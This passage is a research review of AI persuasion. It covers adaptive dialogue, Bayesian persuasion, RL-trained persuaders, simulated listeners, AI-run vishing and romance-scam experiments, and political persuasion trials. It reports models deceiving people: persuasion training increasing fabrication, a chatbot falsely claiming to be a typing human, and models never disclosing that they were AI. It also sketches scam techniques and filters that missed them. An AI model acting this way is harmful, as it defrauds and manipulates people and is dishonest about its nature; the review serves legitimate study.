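An adaptive strategy changes what a model says, rather than how it looks or sounds. The model estimates what the listener believes, chooses a move, observes the reply, updates its estimate and repeats the process. SEAR's agent used a simple version of this loop with fixed stages. Other researchers have trained models to choose better moves, which makes them more persuasive to other models, but there is much less evidence that it makes them more persuasive to people.

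### The loop as a computation

*DiPS* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2026) models an operator who has to persuade residents to leave before a wildfire arrives. The operator can't observe each resident's beliefs, feelings or sense of danger, only the conversation so far, hₜ. At each turn, the system picks a style z, such as empathetic or directive, and a language model writes a message in that style. The system picks the style with the highest Q(hₜ, z), which is roughly the chance that the resident will eventually agree to leave if the operator uses style z now. It learns Q from past conversations, scored 1 if the resident agreed and 0 otherwise.

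A system could also keep explicit probabilities for what the listener thinks. Suppose the operator considers it equally likely that a resident doubts the danger or has no car. The resident then mentions last year's false alarm, which a doubter is four times as likely to do as someone without a car. By Bayes' rule, the odds move from 1:1 to 4:1, so the operator is 80% sure that the resident is a doubter. The operator should therefore talk about the fire before offering a lift. DiPS converts the resident's recent messages into a vector instead of calculating such probabilities, and whatever it has learned about different kinds of resident is implicit in Q.

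### Bayesian persuasion and the prosecutor

Bayesian persuasion, an economic theory that Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow set out in 2011, describes how much a persuader can gain just by controlling what a rational listener finds out. Their main example is a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The lecture notes *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) give a version in which the prior chance of guilt is 0.3 and the judge convicts if the chance reaches 0.5.

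Without an investigation, the judge acquits everyone. If an investigation always revealed the truth, the judge would convict 30% of defendants. The prosecutor can do better by choosing an investigation that sometimes makes innocent people look guilty. Let a be the chance that it reports "guilty" for a guilty defendant, and b the chance that it does so for an innocent one. After a "guilty" report, the judge's belief is

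P(guilty | "guilty" report) = 0.3a / (0.3a + 0.7b)

This reaches 0.5 only if 0.7b is no larger than 0.3a. The chance of a conviction is 0.3a + 0.7b, so the prosecutor wants both terms as large as possible. The prosecutor therefore chooses a = 1 and b = 3/7, or about 43%, which makes the chance of conviction 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6.

A more complicated report couldn't do better, because the judge's beliefs after the report must average to the prior of 0.3. If the judge convicts with probability q and is at least 50% sure of guilt each time, then 0.5q can't exceed 0.3, so q can't exceed 0.6.

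Out of 100 defendants, the judge convicts all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. As *Trust-Aware Embodied Bayesian Persuasion for Mixed-Autonomy* (2025) points out, the judge does this knowing that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions. The judge is right in 70 cases, the same number as acquitting everyone would give, so only the prosecutor benefits from the investigation.

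Most of the assumptions behind this result fail in real conversations. The prosecutor commits to an investigation in advance and reports the outcome honestly, whereas a chatbot can say anything. If the prosecutor could report "guilty" regardless of the findings, a rational judge would learn nothing from the report and would go back to acquitting everyone. The prosecutor also knows the judge's prior belief and threshold, which a chatbot has to guess.

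Two papers relax some of these assumptions. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) shows that a prosecutor who is unsure of the prior should plan for the lowest value that fits the record of past cases. In its example, the prosecutor uses the best rule for a prior of 0.2, under which every guilty defendant and 25% of innocent ones are convicted. *Inertial Updating* (2023) finds that some departures from Bayes' rule change the form of the best signal, but distorting the prior alone doesn't.

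A bigger problem is that many arguments are about values, so there may be no hidden fact to reveal. A persuader can instead try to change what the listener cares about.

### Turning the theory into tests for models

*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) builds test environments based on this theory. The claims come from four collections of human debates and persuasive arguments, including Reddit's ChangeMyView forum. One model argues for a claim, and another plays the listener and rates its position on a seven-point scale from "strongly oppose" (1) to "strongly support" (7). The persuasion gain is the listener's final score minus its starting score.

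Even the best persuader, DeepSeek-R1, gained only 0.23 points with one message. Over three rounds it gained 1.27, compared with 1.04 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.62 for GPT-4o. The paper describes 1.27 as about 18% of the scale, but a seven-point scale spans only six points, so the gain is closer to 21%. Three rounds let a model adapt to the listener but also make more arguments, and the tests don't separate the two effects.

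Cheng and You found that larger models repeated themselves less as the conversation went on, and interpret this as the models adapting what they disclose. This is some evidence of strategy, but a model that simply moves on to its next argument would produce the same pattern. The tests also only slightly resemble the prosecutor's problem, since the persuader doesn't commit to a rule for what it will reveal. The gain measures how much the listener's view changed, not how close the persuader came to the theoretical best.

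The researchers then trained a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, by reinforcement learning. The model tried many messages, and training favoured those that earned a higher reward, measured as the persuasion gain. The listener during training was always Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows average gains over three rounds with PPO, the better-known of the two training methods they tried.

| Listener | Small model before training | Small model after training | DeepSeek-R1 |
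|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.21 | 0.38 | 1.27 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 0.86 | 1.06 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.34 | 1.67 | 1.81 |

Training helped with all three listeners, so the model didn't just learn the quirks of one. But the choice of listener mattered far more than training. The untrained small model moved Mistral further than DeepSeek-R1 moved Llama. A gain of 1.3 points could therefore reflect either a skilled persuader or an easily persuaded listener.

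Rewarding belief change alone can also encourage dishonesty. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) gave persuaders a fixed set of evidence, which made invented evidence easy to spot. Training them only to change the listener's belief substantially increased their use of several dishonest strategies, including fabrication. Cheng and You intend their framework for truthful persuasion, but the reward they describe depends only on the listener's final position.

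### Choosing among psychological strategies

Ju, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested strategy selection more directly in *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models*. They gave models eleven strategies from psychology, such as appealing to authority, flattery, repetition and scarcity. The persuader had to convince another model of a false claim, for example that the writer Eugen Roth worked in Paris instead of Munich. The attempt counted as a success if the listener then gave the false answer.

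When the four models chose their own approach, they tended to repeat themselves, and even the best persuader succeeded less than half the time. Telling them to use a particular strategy often helped, but the best strategy depended on the model and the subject. Scarcity raised the success rate by 15% when Llama played both roles, and fluency worked particularly well for GPT-4o. The false facts fell into four subject areas, and for most models no strategy was best in all four.

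They then trained three of the models on pairs of messages about the same false fact, one that had worked and one that had failed. After training on 3,000 facts, the models used a wider range of strategies without being told to and succeeded more often.

The persuader chooses its strategy from the false fact alone, before the listener has said anything, so it adapts to the topic more than to the listener. The measured success also depends on how the question is worded. Listeners gave the false answer less often when the researchers reworded the question, which suggests that some had only picked up the wording of the message. And a strategy that makes a model repeat a false fact about a writer may not persuade a person who knows the truth or would look it up.

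### Following people's beliefs through a conversation

Building better simulated listeners requires data on how people change their minds. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* collected this data by asking people how much they agreed with a claim, from 0 to 100, before a conversation with GPT-5, after each of its messages and at the end. GPT-5 argued against each person's initial position, and its instructions allowed it to lie.

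The main comparison involved 171 people. Thirty-two discussed a standard debate topic with GPT-5 by text, and 106 used text to discuss a decision in their own lives, such as whether to leave a stressful job. Another 24 discussed standard topics by audio, with a synthetic voice reading GPT-5's replies. The remaining nine were a control group who chatted about something unrelated. All three persuasion groups moved further toward GPT-5's position than the control group did (p ≤ 0.002 for each). However, the control group was small, and the researchers recruited some groups at different times.

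Persuasion was uneven among a further 84 people who discussed whether social media is making people stupid. The researchers sorted them into two clusters by how their beliefs moved. The 44 people in one cluster shifted by an average of only 0.039, while the 40 in the other shifted by an average of 0.437. These figures are probably fractions of the scale, or about 4 and 44 points out of 100. People in the second cluster moved a lot early on, then moved partly back.

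The overall average would be about 23 points, more than twice the shift in the large UK trial of political conversations. Many people probably hold their views about social media less firmly than their views about politics. Some of the shift may also be unrelated to GPT-5's arguments. GPT-5 always argued against the person's starting position, so anyone whose first answer was more extreme than they meant would seem persuaded when they corrected it. The paper doesn't compare these 84 people with a control group, which would have removed this effect.

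Presenting itself as trustworthy or expert didn't seem to help GPT-5 persuade people. Among the 32 people with standard topics, it persuaded less when it did this more, and the same pattern appeared in 750 older debates. This is only a correlation, and GPT-5 may have done this more when a conversation was already going badly.

### Building a listener from the data

The study's simulated listener keeps a small network of beliefs. The claim under discussion is linked to three or four related beliefs, so accepting that short videos reduce attention spans makes it more likely that the listener will agree that social media makes people stupid. When a message arrives, a language model splits it into separate claims and scores how strongly each supports the persuader's side (p, from 0 to 1), which beliefs it concerns, and whether it relies on logic, emotion or authority. Ordinary arithmetic then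 updates the beliefs. For a supporting claim, the odds of the belief are multiplied by

1 + 2f(p − 0.5)

where f depends on the claim's relevance and on how susceptible this listener is to its style. With f = 0.3 and p = 1, the multiplier is 1.3, and a belief of 50% rises to about 57%. Finally, a language model writes a reply that fits the new beliefs.

The researchers compared this listener with a plain language model told to play the same part. GPT-5.4 read the conversations and rated how human each listener seemed out of 100, giving the network 81.3, real people 80.0 and the plain model 64.7. The network also resisted a deliberately weak persuader that only repeated "This proposition is true", while the plain model changed its view more in response to this persuader than to GPT-5. When six persuaders, including this one and several leading models, argued with each listener, the weak persuader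 ranked second with the plain model and last with the network.

These results suggest that the plain model is a poor stand-in for a person, but they don't show that the network is a good one. GPT-5.4 may misjudge what seems human, and no people faced the weak persuader.

A more direct test gave each simulator the starting beliefs of real participants and compared its final beliefs with those of other people who had similar starting beliefs. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.143 for the network and 0.145 for the plain model, compared with 0.151 when one real person was used to predict another. People with similar starting beliefs differ so much in their final beliefs that this test can hardly distinguish a good simulator from a bad one. The test covered only the claim about social media, and the researchers treat the result as a pilot.

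### Whether a strategy that moves a simulated listener moves a person

If simulated listeners respond differently from people, training a model against them could teach it the wrong strategies. The best evidence of such a difference comes from *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026), which used 2,790 real conversations between a sales chatbot and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which ended in payment. At several points in a conversation, a model read everything so far and wrote the customer's next message, which Chen compared with the real one.

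The simulator was accurate for customers who went on to buy. For those who didn't, it showed too much interest, with 13.5% of its messages expressing resistance, compared with 25.1% of real customers' messages. After a sales pitch, simulated customers kept considering the offer 75% of the time, compared with 45% for real customers. Pressure therefore looked more effective than it was. Telling the simulator that it could act bored or impatient reduced the average error, but mostly by making simulated buyers too cold.

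Simulators can also exaggerate the size of an effect. Doudkin, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025), in *AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans*, ran the same conversations about the environment with about 1,200 real people, 1,200 simulations based on those people and 1,200 invented characters. With a chatbot that didn't personalise its messages, support for climate policies rose by about 1.4 points out of 100 among real people, 5.0 among their simulated versions and 10.1 among the invented characters.

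The study found no evidence that simulations ranked the strategies correctly, which would have made their exaggerated effects matter little. The invented characters' support for climate policies after each strategy correlated at −0.91 with that of real people, so the ranking was roughly reversed. But there were only four strategies, the correlation could be due to chance (p = 0.09), and the strategies didn't differ detectably in effectiveness, so there was little difference to predict. The researchers had chosen these four because they did best in 15,000 earlier simulations, yet they barely changed real people's views.

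Strategy selection is especially vulnerable to this problem. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) argues that people resist persuasion for different reasons, such as a settled belief, a threat to their identity or a dislike of being pushed, and that simulated listeners mostly lack these differences. A model can't learn to tell these reasons apart if every simulated listener resists for the same one.

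An artificial listener can also be harder to persuade than a person. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, OpenAI's o3 and human persuaders tried to persuade a listener to choose one of three policies by revealing some facts and withholding others. In some games they could see what the listener knew and valued, and in others they had to find out. The listener was a program that responded only to relevant facts, a person playing an assigned role, or a person with their own views.

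| Listener | o3, listener's mind hidden | o3, mind revealed | Human persuader, mind hidden | Human persuader, mind revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational program | 6% | 65% | 29% | 22% |
| Person in a role | 51% | 66% | 34% | 35% |
| Person with own views | 43% | 94% | 37% | 54% |

Against the program, o3 failed unless it was shown the listener's mental state, because it didn't ask the right questions. It asked people even fewer questions, about one every two games, yet persuaded around half of them. People volunteered information, and they may have been happy to choose the persuader's policy when two seemed equally good. A model can therefore persuade people without building a detailed picture of them. The 94% success rate suggests that giving the model such a picture helps, but it comes from 18 games, and the advantage over the version that hid the listener's mental state wasn't reliable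 when the researchers included games they had originally excluded.

Some evidence supports simulated listeners. Chen's simulator was accurate for buyers. In Cheng and You's study, 45 people read 149 conversations, and their judgements suggested that the simulated listener's views had shifted in a reasonable direction and by a reasonable amount. But a reader can find such a shift plausible without being persuaded by the same argument.

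Zhang and colleagues ran a more convincing test of DiPS by trying the same persuaders on both simulated and human listeners. They compared it with a model that had no special training and one that could look up examples from past conversations. With simulated residents, DiPS did worst, succeeding in 17 of 27 conversations, while the untrained model succeeded in 22. With people playing the residents, DiPS did best, with 44 successes out of 54, but the untrained model had 42. That difference of about 4 percentage points has a margin of error of roughly 15 points. The simulation gave the wrong ranking, if there is a real ranking at all, and choosing a new style at every turn had no clear advantage over letting an ordinary model talk. The people were also acting and did not have to leave a real home.

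## Scam experiments with live participants: phone calls and a week of messages

SEAR's figure of 93.3% who would open a photo link comes from a survey, but a few experiments measured what people did when a model asked them for something. In one, an automated caller got confidential company details from 52% of 240 people who were playing a secretary. In another, about 46% of 22 people installed an app that a model recommended after a week of friendly messages, compared with 18% when the partner was human. These results show that a model can get people to comply through conversation. Whether it succeeds by adapting to them is much less clear, because neither experiment tested a fixed script for comparison.

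### An automated caller and an invented company

*On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues, 2024; revised as *Sounds Vishy*, 2025) tested a vishing system called ViKing. Vishing is phishing by phone, where a caller poses as someone trustworthy to get private information. ViKing converted the other person's speech to text, had GPT-4 Turbo write a reply and read it out in a synthetic voice. Newer models can take in sound directly, so ViKing is now mostly of historical interest.

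The 240 participants came from Prolific, a website where people take part in paid studies. Each played a secretary at an invented company, Innovatech Solutions, and had a page of fictional information about it. Some of this was public, such as the address and opening hours, and the rest was confidential, including the chief executive's direct number and the secretary's own password and social security number.

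Each participant answered three calls in random order. Two were harmless, such as a courier asking about a delivery, and one tried to obtain a confidential item. Participants didn't know that the callers were automated or that one of them had bad intentions. The researchers gave four groups of 60 people increasingly strong warnings beforehand:

| Instructions before the calls | People who disclosed | Share (95% confidence interval) |
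|---|---|---|
| Be professional | 46 of 60 | 77% (64–87%) |
| Don't give confidential information to unknown callers | 35 of 60 | 58% (45–71%) |
| The same, with examples such as passwords and direct numbers | 23 of 60 | 38% (26–52%) |
| A stronger warning, adding that phone scammers had already targeted the company | 20 of 60 | 33% (22–47%) |

The strongest warning cut disclosure by more than half, from 77% to 33%. The last step made little difference, since the drop from 38% to 33% is well within the margin of error of about 17 points. The groups took part one after another, so they may have differed in other ways, but that is unlikely to explain the overall fall.

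People gave away the chief executive's number most often (49 of 80 attempts), then the social security number (40 of 80) and the password (35 of 80). Of the 116 people who didn't disclose anything confidential, 61 refused outright and 48 put the caller off, for example by offering to transfer the call or asking for an email. Four ran into technical faults, and three gave false information. Putting the caller off worked even if the secretary hadn't recognised the scam, which is a reason to give staff a routine to follow as well as telling them to be suspicious.

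These percentages are not estimates of how many real secretaries would reveal a password. Participants lost nothing by giving away invented data, and they had agreed to help callers. A real employee would have more to lose, but might also be busier and less alert than someone who has just watched an instructional video. Figueiredo and colleagues caution against applying their results directly to the real world.

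### How natural the calls seemed

Before they learned that the callers were automated, 50.4% of participants rated the conversation mostly or completely natural, and about 46% found the caller mostly or highly credible. The paper also reports 68.3% for credibility, but that figure includes people who chose "neutral". 42.5% felt that much or all of the conversation was scripted, even though the model composed its replies during the call.

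After the researchers revealed that the callers were automated, 82% of participants said they had suspected this immediately or within a few exchanges. That leaves 43 people who didn't report an early suspicion. Since 124 people gave away confidential information, at least 81 of them did report one. Some may have overestimated how quickly they noticed, and the question wasn't specifically about the scam call. Even so, sounding human doesn't seem to have been essential. Companies use automated callers for ordinary business, so participants may not have seen an artificial voice as a reason to refuse.

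The voice was the most common clue, followed by a lack of emotion and slow replies. Participants also complained that ViKing interrupted them or started speaking when they paused. This was a particular problem when people spelled out a password, because ViKing sometimes took the first few characters for the whole answer.

Short recordings remove most of these clues. In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) played 16 clips to 22 US listeners. Each clip was the first 10 to 15 seconds of a scam call, and half used synthetic voices. The human and synthetic speakers read the same four texts, including the same hesitations, once calmly and once urgently. Listeners labelled 37.5% of the clips correctly.

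The paper describes this as worse than chance because guessing between two answers would give 50%. But listeners could also answer "unsure", which the researchers counted as wrong. Someone who answered "unsure" a quarter of the time and guessed the rest would score 37.5% on average. A separate analysis, which accounts for any general preference for one answer, found that listeners could barely tell the voices apart, which fits guessing better than being systematically wrong.

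The most common answer was wrong for 11 of the 16 clips. Listeners took six of the eight synthetic clips for human and five of the eight human ones for AI. Many treated pauses and "um" as signs of a real person, although the researchers had written these into the text for both kinds of voice.

The study is small and used only four voices, all American men. The human speakers read from a text, which can make anyone sound artificial. The listeners also couldn't ask a question and hear how long the answer took, and they didn't have to decide whether to do what the caller asked. The results show that a voice alone is poor evidence of who is calling, but they don't show that people are helpless in a live conversation.

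### A week with two partners

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) studied romance-baiting, a scam in which someone builds a friendship or romance with a victim over weeks and then persuades them to put money into a fake investment. The experiment simulated the trust-building stage using only text messages, so the model and the participants couldn't see or hear each other.

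Thirty-two people from a university community and related networks enrolled, and 22 finished. Each exchanged messages with two partners over seven days, for at least 15 minutes a day with each partner. They believed both partners were people, but one was a system running mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It kept summaries of earlier days, waited before replying and sometimes restarted a conversation that had gone quiet.

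The human partners were university staff with six hours of training. Their personas were similar to the model's, and they had the same general instructions, which the researchers had based on real scammers' methods. But the human and the model each had their own daily topics, so the two conversations differed in more than who was writing.

At the end of the week, participants rated both partners on several trust scales. The model scored higher on emotional trust (p = 0.004), which includes being able to confide in someone, and on feeling connected (p = 0.020). It also scored higher on reliability (p = 0.076) and on trust in online conversation (p = 0.085), but these differences could more easily be due to chance. Its overall score, an average of these scales, was also higher (p = 0.007). This is fairly good evidence that these participants trusted the model more, especially with their feelings.

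Participants also talked to the model much more than to the human, sending it 70% to 80% of their messages. The paper calls this nearly twice as many as they sent to the human, but those shares mean 2.3 to 4 times as many. People may have trusted the model more partly because they spent more time with it, which complicates the comparison. The staff did the chatting as part of their regular duties, so other work shouldn't have held them back, but the model tended to restart quiet conversations, which may have kept people talking. Professional scammers also have far more practice than these staff, and usually a stronger motive.

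### How certain the 46% and 18% are

On the seventh day, each partner asked the participant to download and try a harmless app. Of the 22 participants, 10 (about 46%) did so for the model and 4 (18%) did so for the human. Both rates are very uncertain, with 95% confidence intervals of 24% to 68% for the model and 5% to 40% for the human.

Overlapping intervals don't settle whether the difference is real, because every participant received both requests. The right test looks only at people who installed one app but not the other. The paper doesn't say how many there were, but the totals limit the possibilities:

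| People who installed both apps | Only the model's app | Only the human's app | Chance of a split at least this uneven if the partners were equally effective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 0 | 3% |
| 3 | 7 | 1 | 7% |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 11% |
| 1 | 9 | 3 | 15% |
| 0 | 10 | 4 | 18% |

The probability in the first row is that of tossing a coin six times and getting the same side every time, which is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3%. It falls below the usual 5% threshold only in this case, where everyone who installed the human's app also installed the model's. Gressel and colleagues describe the difference in compliance as significant but report no test of it.

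The requests also differed. The human recommended a puzzle app and the model recommended a productivity app, and they gave different reasons for asking. The model had mentioned its app two days earlier as something it was helping a friend improve. Some participants may have wanted a productivity app more, or been glad to help with a friend's project. Swapping the apps for half the participants would have controlled for app preference.

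Ashraf (2026), in *Synthetic Trust Attacks*, nevertheless treats the two percentages as "direct empirical evidence" that AI already outperforms human operators at gaining trust and compliance. The experiment better supports the weaker claim that a model from early 2025 could keep up a friendship by text for a week and then get a fair number of people to do a small favour. The researchers who ran it also point out that agreeing to install a free app is much easier than agreeing to hand over savings.

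### Trusting a partner and identifying it afterwards

After filling in the trust ratings, participants learned that one of their partners had been an AI and had to say which. Twenty of the 22 chose correctly, compared with the 11 expected from guessing. This seems hard to reconcile with their greater trust in the model.

Gressel and colleagues suggest hindsight bias, in which people reinterpret earlier events once they know the outcome. During the week, a partner who was always kind and interested seemed like a good friend, but once participants knew that one partner was artificial, they saw the same behaviour as a clue. One participant had briefly suspected the model because its answers were so caring, and asked whether it was using AI to write them. The model replied that it was typing between work projects, and the participant believed this.

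The question had also become much easier, because participants only had to decide which of two familiar partners was more like a machine, rather than whether a stranger was one. A person could find both partners convincing and still notice that one was more attentive and knew more. The high score therefore doesn't mean that 20 people would have spotted the model without being told.

Some participants may have had stronger doubts during the week than they later admitted, but those doubts wouldn't necessarily have lowered their ratings. One question asked whether they could talk freely to their partner, and someone can feel that way about a chatbot. Similarly, many people in the ViKing experiment disclosed information to a caller they said they had suspected of being an AI.

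Asking the model whether it was an AI wouldn't have helped. The researchers gave GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 the same role and asked them that question 300 times in all, and none of the models ever disclosed that it was an AI.

### What the experiments say about adaptive dialogue

Both systems adapted in the basic sense that they responded to what people said. ViKing could respond to questions its designers hadn't expected, but this didn't always help. When one participant tested it by asking for the chief executive's name, it made one up, and the participant ended the call.

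To show that adaptation increased disclosure, the researchers would have needed a comparison, such as a recorded caller that asked for the same information whatever the participant said. A recording like that might have done quite well in the group with the mildest instructions, where 18 of 20 people gave away the chief executive's number. ViKing's successful scam calls lasted only about a minute and a half on average, which leaves little time to learn about someone.

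During the week of messages, the model could refer back to what a participant had told it days earlier. This may have helped it gain trust, but warmth that would please almost anyone could also explain the result. Removing the model's memory of previous days while keeping its tone and persistence would have helped to separate these explanations. The experiment shows that sight and speech aren't necessary for gaining trust, but not whether they would have added anything.

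Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025), in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, came closer to testing strategy. They randomly assigned 502 people to chatbots using one of four approaches and counted the personal details each person revealed. The ordinary chatbot made no special effort to collect details. The direct one kept asking for them, the helpful one answered the user's request before asking, and the sympathetic one also offered emotional support and shared stories.

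All three chatbots that sought personal details obtained more than the ordinary chatbot. The direct and helpful chatbots collected similar amounts, and both collected more than the sympathetic one. The paper's abstract nevertheless calls the sympathetic chatbot's social approach the most effective. People found that chatbot less intrusive and were less likely to say they had given it false information. The researchers confirmed that 40 people had given false details, either by comparing their answers with their Prolific records or by spotting obvious inventions. Of these people, 33 had talked to the direct or helpful chatbot and only four to the sympathetic one. A subtler strategy may therefore produce fewer but more reliable details.

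This is useful evidence that strategy affects what people do, but it doesn't test adaptation either, because all four chatbots could respond to the user. The closest thing to a fixed script was a form that offered a more personalised chat in exchange for personal details. Only 24% of people who saw the form disclosed anything, compared with over 90% of those who talked to one of the three chatbots that asked for details. However, people could easily skip the form, while the chatbots kept asking, so persistence could explain much of the difference. The details people disclosed were mostly not very sensitive, with age, hobbies and country the most common.

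### How the researchers protected participants

Participants in a deception experiment can't give fully informed consent, because the experiment has to hide something from them. ViKing's researchers recruited only people who had agreed in advance to studies involving deception. Because the company was fictional, a successful scam exposed nobody's real password. The researchers also replaced participants' names and phone numbers with codes and explained the purpose of the study afterwards.

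The week-long experiment carried a different risk, because participants could become attached to a partner who didn't exist. Gressel and colleagues screened people for severe distress and kept the conversations platonic. Software monitored the messages for signs of distress, a researcher reviewed them twice a day, and the team had rules for stopping a conversation and referring someone for help. Participants learned the truth immediately after the experiment and could have their data deleted. Although one participant wrote "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real," the researchers report no cases of harm.

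Zhan and colleagues collected real personal details, so they ran the chatbots and the analysis on their university's own computers instead of sending the data to an outside company. Participants could withdraw their data after learning the study's full purpose.

Other studies avoid deceiving people, but their evidence is weaker. In *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), participants knew the phishing emails were simulated and chose what they would do with each one, so the study measured stated willingness rather than clicks. In *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks* (2026), Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues gave 4,100 US adults recordings or transcripts of scam calls. Overall, 16.5% said they would or might comply, and up to 36% did when the caller posed as a relative in distress. That sample is far larger than ViKing's, but nobody received a call. *I Do Intend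 to Deliver* (2026) and *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams* (2026) use models as both scammer and victim, which removes the risk to participants but doesn't show how a person would react.

### Conversational AI in real fraud

Former scam workers say they used language models in scam conversations, mostly as writing aids. Between 2022 and 2025, Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked in romance-baiting operations in Southeast Asia. Most were low-level workers, predominantly survivors of human trafficking, and 30 had more senior or specialised roles. The researchers began asking about AI in late 2024, and all 34 people they interviewed from then on said they used ChatGPT in their daily work.

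Workers typically used the chatbot to improve the tone of their messages, translate them, or draft a reply based on the victim's messages. Drafting from the chat history is a form of adaptive dialogue, but a person still decided what to send. Some operations were also testing automated greetings and a setup in which one worker used a model to answer several victims at once. The researchers received no reports of a model running the whole trust-building stage by itself.

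The interviews can't show how common these practices are across the industry. The researchers found interviewees through charities, survivor networks and existing contacts, and they didn't audit the operations' computers. Their estimate that 87% of scam labour goes into first contact and trust-building comes from staffing data for one division of about 300 people in Myanmar.

Workers at some operations also described software that swapped their faces during short video calls, so that several people could share one persona. A person still does the talking on these calls. The best-known video case is further from conversational AI. According to Ashraf, an employee in Hong Kong transferred about HK$200 million in January 2024 after a video conference with fake colleagues, who appeared in pre-recorded footage.

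Moderation software may not detect scams when the messages are friendly. Gressel and colleagues tested three filters on 250 invented romance-baiting conversations, and none detected the scam. The few messages they flagged were false alarms, such as a playful remark that one filter misclassified as harassment. However, one of the filters, Meta's Llama Guard 3, flagged 97.6% of invented tax-scam conversations, which contain obvious threats.

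The insiders said the main obstacle to fuller automation was cost, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than models. ViKing's scam calls cost about 39 cents each at 2024 prices, but they averaged less than two minutes, while romance-baiting takes weeks or months. The researchers expect that even where models take over the early messages, senior scammers will still handle the final stage of persuading the victim to send money.

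## Experiments that separate strategy, tailoring and facts in text conversations

Political persuasion by text is much cheaper to study than live scams, and researchers have run trials large enough to measure the effect of one feature at a time. In the largest trial, telling a model to supply facts and evidence raised its persuasive effect by about 2 points on a 0 to 100 scale, while giving it information about the participant added less than half a point. Several changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

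None of these trials tested sight, but the value of personalisation limits how much a camera could help just by identifying the listener.

### How one trial varied several things independently

The main evidence comes from *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, which Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues published in *Science* in December 2025. They tested 19 models on UK adults in three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025. The paper reports 76,977 participants, but many people took part more than once, so the number of different people was 42,357. Several of the researchers later ran the petition experiments.

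Each person rated their agreement with statements about a political issue from 0 to 100 before and after discussing the issue with a model. The study covered 707 issues. Conversations could last from two to ten turns and averaged seven turns and nine minutes. The researchers measured effects against a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

This is a larger version of the two-by-two experiment. The design independently randomised which model a person talked to, which of eight strategies the model's instructions described, and whether the model received information about the person. People whose model was instructed to use storytelling therefore had, on average, the same mix of models and the same amount of personalisation as everyone else, so any difference in their ratings must come from that instruction. The first experiment focused on model size, the second on training for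 persuasion, and the third on leading commercial models.

| Change | Effect on attitudes, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation instead of a static message (GPT-4.5) | +3.60 | 2.55 to 4.65 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 version | +3.50 | 2.91 to 4.09 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model, open models | +2.32 | 1.89 to 2.75 |
| Instruction to supply information instead of a basic instruction | +2.29 | 1.84 to 2.75 |
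| Ten times as much computation in training | +1.59 | 1.07 to 2.13 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model, commercial models | +0.63 | 0.21 to 1.05 |
| Personalisation | +0.43 | 0.22 to 0.64 |
| Training on successful conversations, open models | +0.26 | −0.17 to 0.69 |

Model size, measured here by the amount of computation used in training, mattered most among the smallest models. The smallest model moved people by 1.2 points and the largest open one by 8.7. Among commercial models, the researchers found no clear relationship between size and persuasion. The two versions of GPT-4o differed by 3.5 points. OpenAI hasn't published their sizes, but the researchers assume they are the same, which would mean that OpenAI's later training made the difference. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven newer commercial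 models in experiments with 19,145 people and found Anthropic's Claude models the most persuasive.

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested two ways of training models to persuade. Training them to imitate about 9,000 successful conversations had no detectable effect. The other method used a reward model, a separate model trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's attitude. At each turn, the persuader wrote at least 12 possible replies and the reward model picked one. This helped open models more than commercial ones, perhaps because the commercial models' candidate replies were too similar for the choice to matter much.

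The reward model is the closest thing in this trial to a trained adaptive strategy. It scored each reply using the conversation so far, and it was trained on the attitudes of real people instead of simulated listeners. But it may have selected replies that would have worked on anyone. Comparing it with a reward model that wasn't given the earlier conversation would help settle this.

### How a gain of 51% can be three points

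According to the paper's abstract, training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51%. That figure seems to come from Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest open model in the second experiment. Llama-3.1-8B moved attitudes by 5.93 points without the reward model and by 8.97 points with it, a 51% increase.

The 51% increase is large partly because the starting effect was small. The much larger Llama-3.1-405B went from 7.64 to 9.76 points, a gain of 2.12 points or 28%. The abstract's 27% for strategy instructions is the relative increase from 8.34 points with the basic instruction to 10.60 with the instruction to supply information. Neither percentage measures how many more people changed their minds.

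Combining the best settings had a larger effect. The researchers used a statistical model to find the 500 conversations with the most promising combinations of model, training, instruction and personalisation. These conversations moved people by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average conversation. Among people who had disagreed with the model's position at the start, the shifts were 26.1 and 15.2 points.

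### Conversations and single messages

Some participants read a 200-word message written by the model instead of talking to it. The message moved attitudes by 6.1 points with GPT-4o and 6.9 points with GPT-4.5. Conversations moved them by 2.94 points more with GPT-4o and 3.60 points more with GPT-4.5. These are relative gains of 48% and 52%, although the paper reports the first as 41%.

For GPT-4o, the researchers asked people again a month later, and the advantage had disappeared:

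| | Immediately | One month later |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation with GPT-4o | 8.80 | 3.17 |
| Static message by GPT-4o | 6.05 | 3.00 |

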